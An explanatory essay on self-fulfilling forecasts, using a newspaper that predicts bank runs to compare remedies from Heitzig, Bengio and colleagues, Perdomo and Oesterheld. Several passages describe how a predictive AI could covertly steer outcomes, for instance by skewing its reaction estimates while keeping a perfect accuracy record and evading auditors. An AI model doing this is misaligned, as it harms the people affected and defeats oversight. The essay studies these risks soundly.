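This classification is almost a matter of logic, so it proves little by itself. It matters because the answers lead to different outcomes for the same bank. The bank's accounts and its depositors' habits are the same whether the newspaper prints 10%, 30% or 90%, yet the probability of a run becomes 10%, 24.6% or 90% respectively. The accounts and habits therefore can't settle the outcome without a rule that turns them into an answer, and whoever supplies that rule influences the outcome.

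Counterfactual scoring still leaves a choice of rule. Its defenders could object that nobody picks the baseline, because it is a fact about depositors, and that is right for any single forecast. But the rule "print the lowest self-fulfilling forecast" also gives an answer that depends on facts about depositors. That answer is 10%, while "print the baseline" gives 30%, and the facts don't settle which rule to adopt.

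When a conditional forecast affects the outcome only through the circumstance it is conditional on, each circumstance can have exactly one correct forecast. This isn't a counterexample, because the argument applies only when several forecasts would come true.

Randomising does not offer a way out either, although Perdomo's randomised predictors match outcomes on average however sharply readers react. On the road where drivers change their behaviour at 50%, a service that alternates between 49% and 51% is still wrong by about 40 points every day. A newspaper that alternates between 10% and 90% for the bank is right every time, but it is choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts by chance.

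### Saying nothing

The newspaper could also print no forecast, but Heitzig, and Bengio and colleagues, treat withholding a forecast as an answer with its own effect on the outcome. If 30 in every hundred banks have a run when no forecast is printed, silence leads to 20 more runs per hundred than printing 10%, and 60 fewer than printing 90%. A forecaster that can choose silence case by case therefore has one more outcome it can bring about without being wrong.

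Withholding a forecast still informs readers who know the rule for withholding it, as when a newspaper leaves out only alarming forecasts. If a forecaster left a blank whenever several forecasts would come true, depositors who saw the blank would learn that a bank run is possible. In Bengio and colleagues' design, a withheld answer can also trigger a fallback policy, so whoever writes that policy decides what happens next.

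A newspaper that never forecasts bank runs permanently gives up its choice among self-fulfilling forecasts. But it also gives up useful forecasts about ordinary banks, and a fragile bank's depositors can still follow something else, as Merton's depositors followed a rumour.

### Why a single answer has to jump

Rules that pick one stable forecast have another weakness. Suppose bad news makes depositors more nervous, which raises the true probability of a run by a few points after every possible announcement. Good news lowers it in the same way. The self-fulfilling forecasts then change as follows.

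| Change in the true probability after every announcement | Self-fulfilling forecasts |
|---|---|
| 3 points lower | 5.6% |
| 2 points lower | 7.0%, 71.9%, 81.1% |
| No change | 10%, 60%, 90% |
| 3 points higher | 16.2%, 47.5%, 96.4% |
| 5 points higher | 24.1%, 36.5%, 99.4% |
| 6 points higher | 100% |

When the announced probability is between 10% and 60% in the original example, the true probability is lower by at most 5.4 points. If the reaction rises by more than 5.4 points, no forecast in that range can come true, and only the high one remains. Between 60% and 90%, the true probability is higher than the announced one by at most 2.2 points, so if the reaction falls by more than that, only the low forecast remains.

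A rule that always prints a stable forecast must therefore print a low figure for the calmest depositors and a high figure for the most nervous. Every stable forecast is either below 30% or above 76%, so the printed figure can't rise gradually and must jump somewhere. The jump is at least 70 points, because the low and high forecasts available for the same depositors are always at least that far apart. The precarious middle forecast falls as depositors become more nervous, so a rule that used it would still jump by at least 40 points somewhere.

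The designer can decide only where the jump occurs. A rule that prints the lowest self-fulfilling forecast jumps when the reaction has risen by 5.4 points. A rule that prints the highest one jumps when the reaction has fallen by 2.2 points. A rule that starts from the baseline and keeps correcting jumps when the dividing line passes the baseline. Heitzig's narrow range jumps in this last way.

The jump would matter less if the newspaper knew the reaction function exactly, but it has only an estimate. Suppose it prints the lowest forecast that is self-fulfilling under its estimate. If it overestimates every reaction by 5 points, it prints 24.1%, and the true probability of a run is 19.1%. If it overestimates by 6 points, it finds no low forecast that would come true, so it prints 100%, and the true probability is 94.6%, about 75 points higher.

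The margin can be much smaller. If the baseline is 59% and the newspaper corrects its forecast from there, an overestimate of 0.23 points can move the forecast to about 90% instead of 10%. Measuring even one reaction that precisely would take roughly 180,000 similar banks.

A range can jump too. If the baseline stays at 30% and depositors' reaction is 2.2 points lower than in the original example, Heitzig's even-handed range runs from about 7% to 77%. If depositors become slightly calmer still, the high forecasts disappear and the range shrinks to about 7% to 30%. For readers who act on the top of the range, the probability of a run drops from 77% to 22%. If the ends of the range moved smoothly, it would have to keep including figures near 77% even when they could not come true however readers interpreted the range.

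### Reactions that nobody observes

The newspaper sees only the reaction to the figure it prints, a limitation that Heitzig lists as an open problem. Any rule that compares candidate forecasts therefore depends on estimates of how people would have reacted to the other figures.

An error in the model's estimates of how people react to forecasts may never come to light. Suppose the newspaper's model overstates the reaction to every figure below 70% by 6 points and is right about all higher figures. By its estimates, no low forecast would come true, so the newspaper prints 90% even if its rule is to print the lowest self-fulfilling forecast. Ninety in every hundred such banks then suffer runs, and the newspaper's record is perfect. Because it never prints 10%, it never finds out that 10% would also have come true. The 6-point error has caused 80 extra runs per hundred banks, and the record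 would look the same if the error were deliberate.

Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows the reaction function and the payer does not. In that case, the payer can write the selection rule and still leave the choice with the forecaster, who supplies the numbers the rule applies to. An outsider would have little reason to suspect this from the outcomes. Perdomo points out that when a predictor passes accuracy tests of the kind he studies, outcomes look as if they were drawn from its predicted probabilities. An observer might conclude that the predictor has no influence and is just very good at predicting.

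Past records usually can't show how a forecast affects the outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) shows that observing a system's predictions is not, in general, enough to identify their effect on outcomes. A newspaper that studies banks' accounts prints high figures for weak banks, so its records mix the effect of printing a high figure with the effect of weak accounts.

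The paper does find conditions under which records are enough. One is that predictions come in steps while the facts behind them vary continuously. For example, if the newspaper rounds its forecasts to the nearest 10%, two nearly identical banks may receive forecasts of 10% and 20%. A difference in how often such banks suffer runs would then come from the printed figures. This comparison shows the effect of neighbouring figures, but not what a forecast of 90% would do to a bank that would normally receive 10%.

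An experiment could show this, but the harm it causes depends on which forecast is being tested. If the newspaper normally prints 90%, printing 10% for about 140 similar banks should be enough to detect the model's 6-point error, and it would prevent most of the runs at those banks. If the newspaper normally prints 10% and tests whether 90% would also come true, a positive result means about 80 extra runs per hundred banks tested. Withholding forecasts is safer, but it shows only how depositors react when no forecast is printed.

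Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which released predictions influence outcomes and adding the results to the training records. This could teach their Predictor that its answers have effects, but it is much less likely to teach it how frightened depositors behave. In their safety argument, they also compare the Predictor with the best estimate its records allow, and they leave open whether those records contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers.

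### Where each remedy puts the choice

In the table below, someone holds the choice if they can still change the probability of a run while the newspaper does exactly what the remedy requires.

| Remedy | Who holds the choice |
|---|---|
| Paying only for accuracy | The developers hold it through the starting value and the training records, often without knowing it. |
| Scoring only hidden forecasts | The person who decides what happens on hidden days defines the baseline, and so the forecast. |
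| Conditional forecasts | The person who writes the conditions holds it, except that the forecaster keeps any choice the conditions leave open. |
| Rival forecasters | The person who sets the number of rivals and the way to combine their forecasts decides which forecasts can last. |
| A written tie-break based on harm | The person who defines harm shares it with the model that estimates the reaction. |
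| A narrow range from the baseline | The model that estimates the baseline decides which side of the dividing line the range is on, and readers decide where in the range to act. |
| An even-handed range | Readers hold it, along with anyone who summarises the range for them. |

Even Heitzig's rule leaves the designer to choose which sets count as possible answers. He writes that it has no other parameters.

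Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the people whose data a predictor learns from may also hold steering power, because they can use that data to influence social outcomes through the predictor. Suppose 58% of similar banks would have suffered runs last year, but organised groups of customers withdrew together and raised the share to 62%. A newspaper that starts from those records and keeps retraining ends up with a forecast near 90% instead of 10%.

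### Drawing lots and printing the full list

The newspaper could draw lots between the 10% and 90% forecasts. Whichever it printed would come true, and nobody would have selected it for that bank, but someone would still have to set the odds. An even draw leads to runs at 50 of every 100 banks, 20 more than if the newspaper printed nothing. Adding the precarious 60% forecast to an even draw raises the number to about 53.

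Perhaps the most neutral lottery is one that keeps the average number of runs the same as it would be without a newspaper. With a baseline of 30%, the newspaper would draw the 90% forecast for one bank in four, and chance would decide which banks suffered the runs. The newspaper would also face the problem of defining and measuring the baseline again.

Drawing lots can remove the jump in the probability of a run. Suppose the chance of drawing the high forecast rises steadily, from zero when the reaction is 2.2 points lower than in the original example to certainty when it is 5.4 points higher. Overestimating the original reaction by one point then raises the probability of a run by about 12 points. Under the rule that always publishes the lowest forecast, the sixth point of error raised it by 75 points. However, the lottery leaves some banks with a 90% chance of a run when a forecast of 10%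 would also have come true. Depositors might stop following forecasts they know are random, as people did in all the large laboratory groups.

Instead of drawing lots, the newspaper could print all three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, and explain that each would have come true if printed alone. The explanation would be accurate, but it wouldn't predict what happens once people have read all three.

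For a single reader, publishing the full list may be the best solution. Greaves's Bob, whose chance of clearing the chasm equals his confidence, could read the list and choose to be certain of success, so he would decide the outcome himself. Depositors can't do this, because each of them has to guess which figure the others will act on. As with a range, whoever writes the headline may settle the outcome. Depositors may also act on different figures. If a fifth of them act on 90% and the rest on 10%, and the probability of a run is the weighted average of the two, it is 26%, which isn't on the list.

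### Does it matter that someone still chooses?

None of these remedies can remove the choice completely when several forecasts would each come true if made. But the original worry about AI was narrower. It was that a trained system might choose without anyone knowing, for reasons that nobody had set. That worry does not apply in the same way when a named person makes the choice in public, before the first forecast.

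Suppose a banking regulator announces in January that newspapers must print the lowest self-fulfilling forecast, and names the official responsible. If a competitor wants one bank to fail in March, it can't get the rule changed for that bank without a public argument. If the selection happened inside a neural network, people wouldn't know whom to complain to, or even that there had been a choice. The rule can also keep working after it is announced, whereas a lie tends to stop working once people know about it. Depositors who know that the newspaper always prints the lowest candidate will still find that its 10% forecast matches what happens.

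Bengio and colleagues defend their audited criteria in this way, but they concede that a definition of harm good enough to withstand optimisation pressure "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem". They argue that their design can work with an imperfect definition because the definition affects only the check on releases and the safety analysis, not what the Predictor learns.

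Perdomo argues that when predictions influence outcomes, people need to rethink what prediction is for and choose a loss function that reflects the answer. A developer can write a loss that rewards predictions that match the outcome or one that rewards bringing about a particular outcome, and the second at least makes the steering explicit.

Accountability also depends on who controls the choice. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a firm with a large influence over people's behaviour may profit from steering them, so publishing the rule may not be enough if the firm also wrote it. A public rule also doesn't fully answer Heitzig's worry that a system could learn to exploit it, because the system still supplies the estimates. An auditor can confirm that the code printed the lowest candidate on its list, but can't confirm that the list was complete without knowing how depositors would have reacted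 to figures that nobody printed. Publishing a rule therefore does much more to hold its writer accountable than to control the model that supplies the estimates.

### When there is nothing to choose

If the slope of the reaction function is below 1 everywhere, only one forecast can come true, so the selection problem disappears. A newspaper that maximises its score may still exaggerate, however. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest restricting models that report self-fulfilling forecasts to situations where only one such forecast exists and it is desirable.

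Finding out whether a situation qualifies is easier than learning the whole reaction function, because it only requires an upper limit on the slope. The newspaper could randomly print 55% for some banks and 65% for others, then check whether the frequencies of runs differ by more than 10 points. In the bank example they would differ by 12.2 points, and distinguishing this from 10 would take about 3,700 banks in each group. If the slope were 2, it would take about 180 per group, so the reactions that give a forecaster the most secure steering power are also the easiest to detect.

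However, the test has to cover the right range of forecasts. The bank's slope exceeds 1 only between 30% and about 77%, so a newspaper that always prints figures near 10% and varies them by a few points would measure a slope of about 0.4 and might wrongly conclude that no other forecast could come true.

Changing the situation may be easier than finding a perfectly neutral rule. A deposit guarantee, for example, would leave the newspaper only one accurate forecast to print, although someone still decides whether to offer the guarantee. Weaker measures may also work if readers amplify a forecast only slightly, because a few depositors who ignore the newspaper can then be enough to leave only one self-fulfilling forecast.
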